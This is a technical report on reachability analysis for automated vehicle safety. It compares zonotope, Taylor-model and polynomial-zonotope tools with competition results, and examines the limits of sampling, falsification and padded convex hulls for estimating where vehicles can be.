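This matters most when the motion rotates the set. A car that keeps correcting its steering swings from side to side about the lane centre. If the swings do not die down, the car's state moves round a circle on a plot of its offset against its sideways speed, in suitable units. Take an upright square set with sides of length 1 around the centre of this circle, and let each step rotate it by 45°. An upright box around the rotated square has sides of length √2. The next step rotates this larger box, and the upright box around that has sides of length 2. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the computed box has sides of length (√2)⁸ = 16 and 256 times the original area.

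Shorter steps make the box grow more. With 360 steps of 1° each, its side grows about 480-fold, because the algorithm draws 360 boxes instead of eight. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. Althoff and colleagues point out that if an algorithm simplifies the set at every step, a shorter time step no longer reliably reduces its error.

A zonotope passes this test without any growth, since a rotated square still has two generators and eight rotations bring them back exactly. The trouble returns once disturbances add generators and the algorithm has to box some of them. For linear systems with a constant matrix A, there is a way round this, which keeps three separate sets:

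Zₖ = e^{Aτ} Zₖ₋₁, Vₖ = e^{Aτ} Vₖ₋₁, Yₖ = Yₖ₋₁ ⊕ Vₖ₋₁

The set Z tracks the starting states, V tracks the effect of a single step's disturbance, and Y accumulates these effects. The reachable set at step k lies in Zₖ ⊕ Yₖ. The matrix multiplies only Z and V, which never gain generators. Because it never multiplies Y, later steps don't rotate any box the algorithm draws around Y. Time and memory grow in proportion to the number of steps, whereas in the original scheme without simplification they grow with the square of that number.

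### Linearizing the motion of a car

A car that can steer is a nonlinear system because its sideways speed is v sin ψ, where v is its speed and ψ is its heading relative to the lane. Zonotope methods can still handle it if they replace the true motion with a linear model and add a bound on the difference. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, treat this difference as one more uncertain input.

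Let z stand for the state and the uncertain inputs together, and let z* be a point near the middle of the current set. Taylor's theorem gives the rate of change of the i-th state variable as

fᵢ(z) = fᵢ(z*) + ∇fᵢ(z*) · (z − z*) + ½ (z − z*)ᵀ Hᵢ(ξ) (z − z*)

where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives and ξ is some point between z* and z. The first two terms are the linear model. The last is the Lagrange remainder. Nobody knows ξ, so the algorithm bounds the remainder over all the values that ξ could take.

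Suppose the speed is between 14.8 and 15.2 m/s and the heading ψ is within 0.05 radians, or about 3°, of straight ahead. The linear model gives a sideways speed of 15ψ, which ranges from −0.75 to 0.75 m/s. The remainder is at most 0.011 m/s. Including it as an uncertain input adds about 1 cm of uncertainty to the car's sideways position after one second. Doubling the width of both ranges makes the remainder about four times as large, which is why nonlinear analysis works well for small sets and can fail abruptly for large ones.

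Bounding the remainder requires the reachable set, which itself depends on the remainder. Althoff and Dolan therefore assume a generous bound, use it to compute the reachable set for the next time step, and then calculate how large the remainder can be on that set. If the remainder stays within the assumed bound, the assumption was valid, and they recompute the set with the smaller remainder. Otherwise the method stops and reports the plan as unsafe, or splits the set into smaller pieces and tries again.

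One conservative algorithm was tested in simulation on a car model with six state variables and five sources of sensor noise. In a five-second manoeuvre, the car swerves around a pedestrian and returns to its lane ahead of an oncoming vehicle. The algorithm used steps of 0.01 seconds, and the slowest of its parallel processes took 2.24 seconds. Random simulations of the same manoeuvre came close to the edges of the computed set. The true reachable set contains every simulated state, so the computed set can extend beyond it by no more than the gap between those states and the computed edges.

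### Lost dependence between variables

Some excess arises because the algorithm treats two linked quantities as if they could vary independently. Suppose a car is up to 1 m from the centre of its lane. Once a second, its controller measures the offset and moves the car back towards the centre at a constant speed that halves the offset by the next measurement. After one second, the car is at most 0.5 m off. But suppose the algorithm computes the range of possible commands, −0.5 to 0.5 m/s, and allows any of them at any offset. It then has to include a car that starts 1 m left of the centre and moves further left at 0.5 m/s, reaching 1.5 m. If the algorithm repeats this every second, the computed maximum offset after three seconds is about 3.4 m, while the true maximum is 0.125 m.

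If the controller is a simple formula, the engineer can avoid this by inserting the formula into the car's equations, as Althoff and Dolan do. Avoiding it is harder when the controller is a neural network. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe methods that compute the range of the network's outputs and pass it to an existing reachability tool. These methods are often fast, but they lose the link between each state and the command the controller gives in that state, so the bounds can become too loose to be useful, especially if the starting set is large.

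The algorithm can also lose dependence at the end, when it converts states into the space the car covers on the road. Althoff and Dolan's car is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. If its heading is uncertain by 0.05 radians either way, a rectangle that covers the car at every heading is about 22 cm wider and 8 cm longer than the car. Althoff and Dolan then add the full uncertainty in position, as if every heading could occur at every position.

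### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

A Taylor model encloses a function in a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. For a heading ψ of up to 0.3 radians (about 17°), approximating sin ψ by the line ψ gives an error of up to 0.0045, while the cubic polynomial ψ − ψ³/6 gives an error of at most 0.00002. At 15 m/s, using the cubic reduces the error in sideways speed from about 7 cm/s to less than 1 mm/s.

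In reachability analysis, the polynomial gives each later state as a function of time and the starting state. In the lane example, if the starting offset is α, the offset after one second is α − 0.5α, which the algorithm can simplify to 0.5α. If it replaced each term with its range, the terms would no longer cancel.

JuliaReach and similar tools first compute the polynomial without any guarantee and then check it. Every true trajectory satisfies

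x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds

The tool inserts the polynomial and a guessed error interval into the right-hand side. If the resulting error interval fits inside the guessed one, the Taylor model encloses all the true trajectories. If not, the tool enlarges the guess or shortens the time step.

Polynomial zonotopes apply a similar idea to the shape itself. An ordinary zonotope multiplies each generator by its own factor α, while a polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of these factors. Suppose a car drives 10 m in a straight line at an unknown heading of up to 0.3 radians either way. Its possible end points form an arc. The points (10 − 0.45α², 3α), with α between −1 and 1, follow this arc to within 5 cm. An ordinary zonotope is convex and symmetric, so it must also cover the empty space beside the arc. For example, a box aligned with the axes would measure about 0.45 m by 6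 m.

Curved sets require more computation in each step. According to Althoff and colleagues, a linear map takes about n³ operations for n state variables, while the quadratic map that curved sets need takes about n⁴. Doubling the number of state variables therefore multiplies the operations by eight for the linear map and by 16 for the quadratic map. The polynomials also gain terms and need simplification, as lists of generators do.

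### Trading time for tightness

Each source of excess has its own remedy, and the engineer has to decide where extra computing time will help most.

| Source of excess | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Curved or less symmetric sets | More work per step |
| Time step | Shorter steps | More steps, and possibly more wrapping |
| Linearization remainder | Splitting the set, or keeping higher-order terms | More sets to follow, or costlier operations |
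| Simplification | A higher zonotope order | More memory and time |
| Lost dependence | Polynomials in the starting state, or a joint model of car and controller | More terms or more state variables |

Splitting quickly increases the amount of computation. Halving a set in every direction cuts the remainder to about a quarter, but with six state variables it produces 64 pieces. An algorithm can avoid some of this work by splitting only in the directions that contribute most to the remainder.

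Computing an inner set alongside the outer set shows how large the excess is, which helps in deciding whether more effort is worthwhile. For the car ahead, the inner set can be the polygon described earlier, which assumes that the driver changes the acceleration only at the start of each step. The table gives the areas of both sets after two seconds, for a known starting state and without simplification.

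| Time step | Generators in the outer set | Inner area (m²/s) | Outer area (m²/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 | 320.0 | 576.0 |
| 0.1 s | 21 | 340.5 | 391.7 |
| 0.01 s | 201 | 341.3 | 346.4 |

The exact area is 341.3 m²/s. An engineer who didn't know this could still tell from the first row that at most 256 of the 576 m²/s are excess. The gap between the two areas shrinks in proportion to the time step.

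For larger linear systems, Wetzlinger and colleagues obtain the inner set by shrinking an outer set whose error they can bound. This is harder for nonlinear systems because the remainder bound limits the error but does not show which enclosed states the car can reach.

Monotone systems are much easier to enclose, because raising a starting value or an input never lowers any state variable later. The car ahead is monotone, since more speed or acceleration at any moment can only make it faster and take it further. Two trajectories, one with the lowest starting values and inputs throughout and one with the highest, therefore give the tightest possible box. Steering breaks this property, because turning further left moves a car further left but reduces its progress along the road.

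### What current tools achieve

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition in which developers run their reachability tools on shared test problems. The organizers publish the results but do not rank the tools.

The problem closest to this report's subject is a traffic scenario from the CommonRoad collection. A car must follow a planned trajectory without hitting other road users, leaving the road or exceeding its controller's limits on steering and acceleration. The car has five state variables, and the reference trajectory adds five more. The time horizon is the duration of the plan. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) lists three tools that verified the plan: JuliaReach in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and DynIbex in 573. CORA used conservative linearization with steps of 0.005 seconds and a zonotope order of 20.

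JuliaReach, however, solved an easier problem than the others. It can't handle disturbances that vary over time, so its analysis used a constant, unknown value for each one. This can make the reachable set much smaller. For example, if the car ahead had to hold one acceleration for two seconds, its leaf-shaped reachable set would shrink to a straight line between the two tips. JuliaReach's set is an outer approximation only for constant disturbances, and a gust that changes direction could push the car outside it.

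The scenario also assumes that the sensors measure position to within 2 mm, whereas Althoff and Dolan allowed for errors of 8 cm. Errors that large would widen the reachable set, and the same plan might fail the check.

A year earlier, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) recorded 168 seconds for JuliaReach, 150 for CORA and 357 for DynIbex on the same scenario. JuliaReach became five times as fast with the same listed settings after its developers reworked its Taylor model libraries.

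The traffic results show only whether each tool verified the plan, not how tight its set was. The best comparison of tightness in the 2026 report uses a model of enzyme activity with seven state variables and a horizon of 20 time units. The tools started from a small box, with each variable known to within 0.01, and from a large one, with each known to within 0.1. The table shows the width of the final set in one variable.

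| Tool | Final width, small box | Final width, large box | Time, large box |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.9 s |
| CORA | 0.004 | 0.060 | 248 s |
| Ariadne | 0.004 | 0.21 | 299 s |
| DynIbex | 0.01 | 2.07 | 1,820 s |

All four sets enclose the same true set, so with the large box the true width can't exceed 0.031. At least 98% of DynIbex's width is excess, even though it split the starting box into 64 pieces. Making the starting box ten times as wide made JuliaReach's final set about ten times as wide and DynIbex's about 200 times as wide. CORA used linearization for the small box but needed a polynomial method for the large one. JuliaReach's Taylor models were the fastest and the tightest here, so a more elaborate set doesn't necessarily take more time overall.

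A pair of coupled oscillators with five variables gave a similar result. CORA had to split the starting set into 13 parts and took 571 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 0.4 seconds without splitting.

Linear models allow longer horizons and more variables. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) includes three vehicle problems. In the first, a platoon of vehicles may lose its radio link at any moment, and the tools must bound how far the gaps between vehicles can shrink. The second involves a powertrain with play between its gears, and the third involves an electromechanical brake whose controller acts about a thousand times within the horizon.

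| Problem | State variables | Horizon | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, 50 m limit | 9 | 20 s | 7.8 s | 22 s |
| Platoon, 42 m limit | 9 | 20 s | 25 s | 180 s |
| Powertrain, small model | 11 | 2 s | 10 s | 0.006 s |
| Powertrain, large model | 51 | 2 s | 227 s | 0.009 s |
| Brake | 4 and a clock | 0.1 s | 23 s | 0.1 s |

To prove the platoon's 42 m limit instead of the 50 m one, CORA doubled its zonotope order from 400 to 800 and more than halved its time step, and its computing time tripled. For the brake, by contrast, plain boxes were tight enough when JuliaReach used extremely short time steps.

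CORA also proved a 50 m limit for unlimited time, in a version where the platoon loses its link only during certain periods. It enlarged the reachable set at 50 seconds by 1% and showed that the platoon always returns to this enlarged set. The same argument applies again after each return, so the limit holds forever. The proof took 162 seconds.

The developers chose the settings for most of these problems by hand, which makes the tools look easier to use than they are. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that different settings of their tool, Flow*, give vastly different speeds and errors. To test the tools without hand-tuning, the competition generates random linear systems that the developers have not seen, and places the unsafe sets close to the reachable sets. CORA solved all six systems, including one with 5,000 state variables, which took 27 seconds. JuliaReach solved the two smallest,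 with 10 and 50 state variables, but crashed on the one with 100.

Automatic tuning is also possible for nonlinear systems. In *Toward Automated Verification of Dynamical Systems Using Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis*, Wetzlinger (2024) developed an algorithm that adjusts all its own settings as it runs. It solved test problems as fast as algorithms tuned by experts. CORA used such adaptive tuning for the enzyme model, but its developers set the time step and zonotope order for the traffic scenario by hand.

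## Why do sampled trajectories miss reachable states?

A sampling method needs only a simulator, whereas the tools described so far need the model's equations. It draws starting states and inputs at random, simulates a trajectory for each draw and estimates the reachable set from the states where the trajectories end. It can handle models that are too complex for the other tools, such as those with large neural networks, and a computer can run many simulations in parallel. But the simulations may miss some reachable states, including ones in which the vehicle collides.

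### From end points to an estimated set

The simplest estimate is the set of sampled end points. It contains only reachable states, but a small unsafe set can lie between the points and be missed. The convex hull of the end points fills these gaps. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) simulate N runs, drawing for each a starting state, a value for each unknown parameter, and an input and a disturbance for each time step. They then take the convex hull of the N states at each step.

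Simulation keeps the dependence between one step and the next, which set propagation loses. For example, a system might start at 1 and multiply its state at every step by the same unknown constant, either 1 or 2. After two steps, each simulated run ends at 1 or 4, never at 2.

If the exact reachable set is convex, the hull of the sampled end points is an inner approximation, regardless of how many samples are drawn or how they are chosen. The end points lie in the reachable set, and the hull consists of their weighted averages, which a convex set also contains. If the set has a curved edge, as the leaf-shaped set of the car ahead does, the hull of finitely many points always misses part of the set.

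When the reachable set is nonconvex, the hull can include unreachable states as well as miss reachable ones. In the earlier example of a car that drives 10 m in a straight line at an unknown heading, the possible end points form an arc. The hull of N simulated end points is a polygon that touches this arc only at its corners, so it contains those N reachable points and misses all the others. The errors are at most about 45 cm here, but they can be much larger. If a driver may pass a parked lorry on either side, the end points form two clusters, and the hull covers the lorry between them but may leave out the widest swerves. Lew and Pavone suggest sampling each such option separately and computing a separate hull for each.

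They also prove that the hull converges to the hull of the true reachable set as N grows. The main condition is that a run has a nonzero chance of ending in any given part of the reachable set. The theorem does not give a convergence rate, so it does not establish how large N has to be for a given accuracy.

### The car ahead, sampled

The car ahead satisfies this condition, but random runs give a poor estimate of where it can be. Suppose the simulator draws a new acceleration between −8 and 8 m/s² every tenth of a second, with all values equally likely. A two-second run then uses 20 independent draws, a₁ to a₂₀, and ends at

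40 + 0.1 × (1.95a₁ + 1.85a₂ + … + 0.05a₂₀) metres.

Later draws count for less because they have less time to affect the distance. Each draw has a variance of 8²/3 ≈ 21.3, so the variance of the final position is

21.3 × 0.01 × (1.95² + 1.85² + … + 0.05²) ≈ 5.7 m².

The car's position has a mean of 40 m and a standard deviation of about 2.4 m. In 10,000 runs, the sampled positions typically range from about 31 to 49 m, while the exact range is 24 to 56 m.

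In the earlier example of a false "safe", the ego vehicle's front is at the 28 m mark after two seconds, while the car ahead may be at only 24 m. The sampled positions leave a gap of about 3 m, so a check against them passes this plan too. A random run has about a two-in-a-billion chance of ending short of 28 m, so it would take about 500 million runs on average to see one.

The runs stay near the middle because hard braking in one tenth of a second is usually offset by acceleration in another. A run gets close to 24 m only if almost all its draws are close to −8. A shorter time step makes this even less likely. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) point out in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* that refining the time step adds uncertain variables and so increases the error of naive sampling. The table shows the effect for the car ahead, whose true reachable positions extend 16 m either side of the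 mean.

| Time between draws | Draws per run | Standard deviation | Typical reach of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1 | 9.2 m | 16 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 | 5.3 m | 15 m |
| 0.1 s | 20 | 2.4 m | 9 m |
| 0.01 s | 200 | 0.75 m | 3 m |

A driver who can change acceleration more often has more options, yet the sampled set shrinks.

Two runs are enough to find the exact range of positions, one with constant full braking and one with constant full acceleration. For position and speed together, the hull of 40 runs covers 99.8% of the leaf, compared with roughly 30% for the hull of the 10,000 random runs. Each of the 40 runs switches at most once between full braking and full acceleration, at a tenth-of-a-second mark.

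Where the samples fall therefore matters more than how many there are. Lew and Pavone mention that drawing disturbances mostly from near their limits may enlarge the hull. If the simulator chooses full braking or full acceleration with equal probability every tenth of a second, 10,000 runs reach about 14 m either side of the mean, which is enough to reveal the crash at 28 m.

Lew, Bonalli and Pavone show how to choose the extreme runs for a class of nonlinear systems. Alongside the state, they simulate a second vector p, which tracks how much a small push at each moment would move the final state in a given direction. The disturbance always takes the allowed value that moves the final state furthest in that direction. Each starting direction of p gives one trajectory, and the hull of all these trajectories is exactly the hull of the reachable set. For the car ahead, the speed component of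 p changes at a constant rate, so it changes sign at most once, which gives the same single-switch runs as before.

The theorem requires smooth dynamics, disturbances that enter the equations linearly, a rounded set of allowed disturbances and as many disturbances as state variables. The car ahead has two state variables but only one disturbance. For such systems, Lew and colleagues add a small artificial disturbance in the missing directions, which makes the computed hull slightly too large. They can simulate only finitely many directions, and the resulting error shrinks with the square of the spacing between them. The method needs far fewer runs than random sampling, but it requires the model's derivatives as well as a simulator.

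### Missed probability and missed distance

Many sampling methods come with a bound on the probability that a new run, drawn in the same way, will end outside the estimated set. For the car ahead, a new run ends outside the range between the lowest and highest of 10,000 sampled positions only about once in 5,000 times on average, but that range leaves out about 7 m of reachable road at each end.

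In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) ask when a small missed probability implies a small missed distance. It does so only if a run has a reasonable chance of ending near each reachable state. If runs almost never end within a distance r of some reachable state, an estimate can miss that whole neighbourhood and still have an excellent bound on the missed probability.

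They illustrate this with a system that stretches a disc of radius 1 into an ellipse about 2.7 times as long as it is wide. They drew starting states in three ways, all of which could produce any state in the disc, but two drew fewer states near its edge. They then estimated the ellipse by fitting a polynomial boundary to a million end points.

| Density of starting states near the edge | Mean error (Hausdorff distance) |
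|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.007 |
| Falls with the square of the distance to the edge | 0.06 |
| Falls with the fourth power of that distance | 0.18 |

Under uniform sampling, hitting a neighbourhood at the edge takes about four times as many samples when its width is halved. In the third case it takes about 64 times as many. For the car ahead, all 20 draws must be near −8, so the chance that a run ends within a very small distance d of the 24 m mark is proportional to d²⁰. Halving d makes that chance about a million times smaller.

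### How many samples an accurate estimate needs

Uniform sampling doesn't remove the problem when there are many state variables. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples for systems with no free inputs or disturbances, where only the starting state is uncertain. Let F be the function that gives the rate of change of each state, n the state dimension and T the horizon. R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. The aim is an estimate within a Hausdorff distance r of the true reachable set. The confidence parameter β is the allowed chance of missing that aim. The bound applies to a class of problems with these properties:

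- The initial set has no outward corners. Each of its points lies in a ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the set, where r₀ is at most R/4 and not too small compared with r.
- F has a Lipschitz constant L, so two trajectories that start a distance d apart are at most e^{LT}d apart at the horizon.
- The samples are independent, and no part of the initial set gets less than a fixed fraction of the samples it would get under uniform sampling.

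If the number of samples N is below

½ × (e^{LT}R / 2r)ⁿ × ln(1/(2β)),

then every method that uses only the end points fails on at least one problem in this class. On that problem, its error exceeds r with a probability greater than β.

The proof compares two initial sets, each a ball with a small hole in a different place. The system expands both sets by a factor of e^{LT}, after which each hole has a radius slightly more than 2r, so no estimate can be within r of both reachable sets. Samples from one set can distinguish it from the other only if at least one lands where the other set has its hole, and each sample does so with a probability of about (2r / e^{LT}R)ⁿ. The table gives the results for LT = 1, an error of r = R/10 and β = 0.05.

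| State variables | Chance that a sample reveals the difference | Samples required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 185 | 210 |
| 4 | 1 in 34,000 | 39,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 6.3 million | 7.3 million |
| 8 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1.3 billion |

Even two cars with four state variables each require the 1.3 billion simulations in the last row, which would take about 15 days at a thousand simulations a second.

These are worst cases, and a particular system may need far fewer samples. The bound also counts both missing reachable states and including unreachable ones as errors. An estimate that filled in both holes would miss no reachable state, but it would contain unreachable states more than 2r away from the true set. An engineer who only wants to avoid missing states can therefore always choose a larger set, though the end points alone don't show how much larger it has to be.

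Liu and colleagues also calculate how many samples are always enough for every reachable state to have an end point within r. With uniform sampling and the same values, that number is about 160,000 for two state variables and about 9 × 10¹⁷ for eight. The true worst-case requirement lies between this upper bound and the lower bound, which are far apart in high dimensions.

### Corners and contracting systems

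The first version of the bound excludes boxes, the most common shape for an initial set, because they have corners. It also treats every system as if it might expand. An October extension, *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026), removes both restrictions.

They describe corners by a number κ. Around every point of the initial set, the set must fill at least a fraction κ of any sufficiently small ball. At the corner of a square this fraction is 1/4, and at the corner of a box with n dimensions it is 1/2ⁿ. For the dynamics, they replace L with a one-sided Lipschitz constant μ of F. Trajectories that start a distance d apart are at most e^{μT}d apart at the horizon, and μ is negative if they always move closer together. The new lower bound is

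(1 / 2ρκ) × (e^{μT}R / 2r)ⁿ × ln(1/(2β)),

where ρ is the lowest sampling density as a fraction of the uniform one. It holds for sufficiently small κ and for r below e^{μT}R/16. If κ is that of a box, uniform sampling with μT = 1 and the other values as before requires about 850 samples for two state variables and 340 billion for eight. Sharp corners are hard to sample because so little of the set lies near their tips.

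In two dimensions, a corner increased the error only modestly. With 100,000 samples, the error for a triangle with a 7.5° tip was 1.7 times that for a disc of the same area.

Contraction had a much larger effect. In one test, all trajectories spiralled towards a centre. The ordinary Lipschitz constant of F was about 4, which would allow the error to grow by a factor of 3,800 over two time units. Because μ was −1, the error instead fell to 13% of its initial value in that time. For a square initial set, the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy fell from about 30,000 at the start to about 100 after 2.75 time units.

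This helps in estimating how far the ego vehicle strays from its plan, if its controller steadily reduces any deviation. It doesn't help with a driver ahead who can choose a new acceleration at any moment.

Contraction also helps less when the initial set consists of separate pieces. With nine small squares instead of one large one, the number of samples required fell to 45 and stayed there from 3.25 to 5 time units. By then the accuracy target was loose enough for one sample to cover a whole square, but random sampling still had to hit all nine. The same problem can arise in a traffic simulation that has to cover several distinct situations.

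### Adversarial sampling on a robot arm

Lew and Pavone's adversarial sampling uses the first runs to choose better ones. After an initial batch, the algorithm calculates the centre and spread of the end points. It then adjusts each run's starting state and inputs, within their limits, in the direction that moves its end point away from the centre, and simulates the run again. If the target is the final position of the car ahead, this lowers all the accelerations in a run that ended short of 40 m. A large enough adjustment changes them all to full braking, and the new run ends at exactly 24 m.

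Liu and colleagues tested uniform and adversarial sampling on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each link adds an angle and a speed, so the arms have four, six and eight state variables. A weak controller steered the arm along a set path for one second from an uncertain start. They estimated the reachable set as the hull of up to 3,000 end points.

The results lay close to straight lines on a plot of log error against log N. A slope of −0.5 would mean that quadrupling N, the number of samples, halves the error. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in October with a box as the initial set and a simpler adversarial method that doesn't need derivatives of the simulator.

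| State variables | Uniform, first study | Adversarial, first study | Uniform, October | Adversarial, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.281 | −0.354 | −0.333 | −0.422 |
| 6 | −0.209 | −0.270 | −0.253 | −0.287 |
| 8 | −0.166 | −0.222 | −0.216 | −0.234 |

In the first study, halving the error took a larger increase in samples when there were more state variables. With uniform sampling, it took about 12 times as many samples for four variables and 65 times as many for eight. With adversarial sampling, it took about 7 and 23 times as many. These increases are smaller than the worst-case theory would suggest. If the error scales as N^(−1/n) for N samples and n variables, halving it takes 16 times as many samples for four variables and 256 times as many for eight.

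With 3,000 runs, adversarial sampling reduced the error for the largest arm by 31% in the first study but by 13% in the October study. With 2 to 100 runs, it increased the error by 1 to 17% in the October study, because half of the runs were altered copies of earlier ones.

Neither lower bound applies to adversarial sampling, because its samples depend on one another. The bounds also exclude methods that use the model's equations, so two well-chosen runs for the car ahead don't contradict them. They don't cover systems with free inputs, such as that car, either. Liu and colleagues explain that the chance of ending in a given region in such systems depends on how the simulator draws the inputs, and an important region may get almost no samples.

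### Finding failures

Sampling is much better at proving that a plan is unsafe. If the model is right, a single simulated collision is enough, and the engineer can see exactly which manoeuvre caused it. An outer approximation cannot show this. The collision has to occur in one of the runs, though. If the reachable set is nonconvex, an overlap with the hull does not prove that a collision is possible, as in the case of the parked lorry.

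The search for such a run is called falsification. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that purely random search can be hopeless when failures are rare. Most falsifiers therefore score each run by how close it came to failing and use the scores to choose the next one. For the car ahead, the score can be the gap between the two cars after two seconds. Lowering any of the 20 accelerations narrows this gap, so a search that keeps every change that narrows it ends at full braking.

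In more complex systems, a search can get stuck at a near miss that no small change brings closer to failure. Simulated annealing deals with this by sometimes accepting a change that leads away from failure. Path-planning methods grow a tree of trajectories from states they have already visited, so they don't have to start each run from the beginning. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that chooses the next disturbance based on the current state.

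It often helps to try extreme inputs first. The algorithm in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) does this and moves on to more complicated inputs only if the extreme ones produce no violation. It consistently outperformed existing methods on standard test problems. In the case of the car ahead, such a method could find the crash in its first or second run.

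A falsifier may also find crashes that no car could have avoided, such as one in which another driver deliberately rams the ego vehicle. Corso and colleagues describe two ways to make the results more useful: penalizing behaviour that breaks traffic laws, and searching for the most likely failure using a model of how probable each disturbance is.

Sampled sets can also help a planner reject bad routes quickly. Lew and Pavone planned a path around three obstacles for a simulated spacecraft with 13 state variables, an uncertain mass and unknown disturbances. With 100 samples and one round of adversarial adjustment, planning took 0.875 seconds on a laptop. When they started the planner on a route along the wrong side of an obstacle, it found no feasible path, so they could discard that route early. They do not claim that the accepted path is safe for every possible mass and disturbance.

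If a falsifier finds no failure, the engineer has to decide when to stop. Corso and colleagues discuss measures of how well the runs cover the space of possible disturbances. One such measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no run. For the car ahead, the space has 20 dimensions, one for each draw. Trying every combination of only full braking, no acceleration and full acceleration would take 3²⁰ runs, or about 3.5 billion. Corso and colleagues also note that proving a black-box system has no failures may take infinitely many samples.

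## Can padding make a sampled set conservative?

The hull of sampled end points usually falls short of the reachable set. Padding can make up the shortfall by enlarging the hull by a fixed distance on all sides, but it is hard to know how much to add. For the car ahead, 10,000 random runs missed about 7 m of reachable road at each end, so 8 m of padding would have been enough. To choose the padding, an engineer needs to know how far apart two similar runs can end.

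### The padded convex hull

Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, prove how much padding is enough for an algorithm called ε-RANDUP. The ε in its name is the padding distance, written η here because ε already stands for the violation probability. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N independent samples of the uncertain quantities, such as the starting state and the vehicle's mass.
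2. Simulate a run for each sample and record where it ends.
3. Take the convex hull of the end points and pad it by η.

The theorem uses the Lipschitz constant L of the function that turns the uncertain quantities into an end state. If two samples are a distance b apart, their runs end at most Lb apart. Suppose that B balls of radius η/(2L), centred on the edge of the set of uncertain quantities, cover that edge. Let q be the lowest chance that a sample lands in any ball of this size centred on the edge. The padded hull then contains the whole reachable set with a probability of at least 1 − β, where

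β = B(1 − q)^N.

To see why, suppose every ball contains a sample. Each point on the edge is then within η/L of a sample, because both lie within η/(2L) of the same centre. After simulation, the two are at most η apart, so the padding covers the edge of the reachable set, and the hull covers the inside. Any one ball is empty with probability at most (1 − q)^N, so the probability that at least one is empty is at most B(1 − q)^N.

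The argument only works if the edge of the reachable set comes from the edge of the set of uncertain quantities. It fails for the car that drives 10 m in a straight line at an unknown heading. The two extreme headings lead to the ends of the arc, but the point furthest forward comes from the middle heading, straight ahead. In such cases, the balls have to cover the whole set of uncertain quantities, which usually takes many more balls.

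Where the assumption holds, sampling only the edge is much more efficient. For two uncertain quantities that fill a disc of radius 1, with L = 1, 1,000 samples and β = 0.001, the theorem requires a padding of about 0.29 if the samples cover the disc evenly, and about 0.07 if they all lie on its edge.

The number of uncertain quantities matters even more. The car ahead has 20, one acceleration for each tenth of a second. For its position, L is about 0.52 m per m/s², so a padding of 1 m requires balls of radius 0.97 m/s². A uniform sample lands in the ball around the full-braking corner with probability about 10⁻³². The theorem therefore requires more than 10³² runs, although two well-chosen runs give the exact range.

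### Two tests of ε-RANDUP

Lew and colleagues tested the algorithm on a linear system with two state variables and a neural network controller with two layers of five neurons. The possible starting states fill a square with sides of 0.5. With L = 1 and η = 0.02, 101 balls of radius 0.01 are enough to cover the edge of the square. A sample drawn uniformly at random from the edge lands in any given ball with a probability of at least 0.01. The chance that N samples miss at least one ball is therefore at most 101 × 0.99^N, which falls to 0.0001 at N ≈ 1,376, so about 1,400 samples make the padded hull conservative with 99.99% confidence.

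However, they assumed L = 1, on the grounds that the controller makes the system stable. The trajectories of a stable system can still move apart before they converge. If L were 2, the same 1,400 samples would need twice the padding.

They also suggest estimating L by sampling. A network of ReLU units is linear within each of many regions, so the steepest slope across all regions is a valid L, and sampling every region will find it. But random samples can easily miss a small region. With 1,000 regions, the smallest of which fills a millionth of the set, their bound requires about 16 million samples for 99.99% confidence that every region has been sampled.

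In the experiment, ε-RANDUP was faster and tighter than ReachLP, a formal method that bounds the output of each layer of the network. ReachLP's overestimate grew over the nine prediction steps, while the sampled estimate stayed close to the reference set. But Lew and colleagues measured the error of ε-RANDUP without its padding, and their reference set was also an unpadded hull, built from a million samples. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the estimate is accurate than that it is conservative.

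A second experiment used a free-flyer, a robot that uses gas thrusters to move across a table like a small spacecraft. Its mass could be anything from 10 to 18 kg, and the table's tilt could push it with up to 0.015 N along each axis. The controller used 1,000 samples and a padding of 0.03, and it replanned ten times a second. It steered the robot past the obstacles to its goal, whereas a controller that assumed a mass of 14 kg and a level table hit an obstacle. Because the second controller ignored uncertainty, the test doesn't show how much the padding contributed. The problem was also well suited to sampling because it had only three uncertain quantities, all constant during each prediction.

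Lew and colleagues call the padded hull conservative with high probability, where the probability is over the draw of the samples. After a good draw, the hull contains every reachable state, even those that random runs almost never reach, but after a bad draw it may miss some. If a planner draws new samples ten times a second with β = 10⁻⁴, it could get a bad draw every 17 minutes on average. Lowering β to 10⁻⁹ would extend this to about three years and would take only about 2,500 samples in the neural-network example. These probabilities are not guaranteed, however, if the assumed L is too low.

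### Covering the starting set without chance

An engineer who knows L doesn't need random samples. In the neural-network example, 50 points spaced 0.04 apart around the square put every part of its edge within 0.02 of a sample. If L = 1, padding the hull of their end points by 0.02 is certain to enclose the reachable set. The 1,400 random samples need the same padding and assumptions but leave a small chance that the padded hull doesn't enclose the set.

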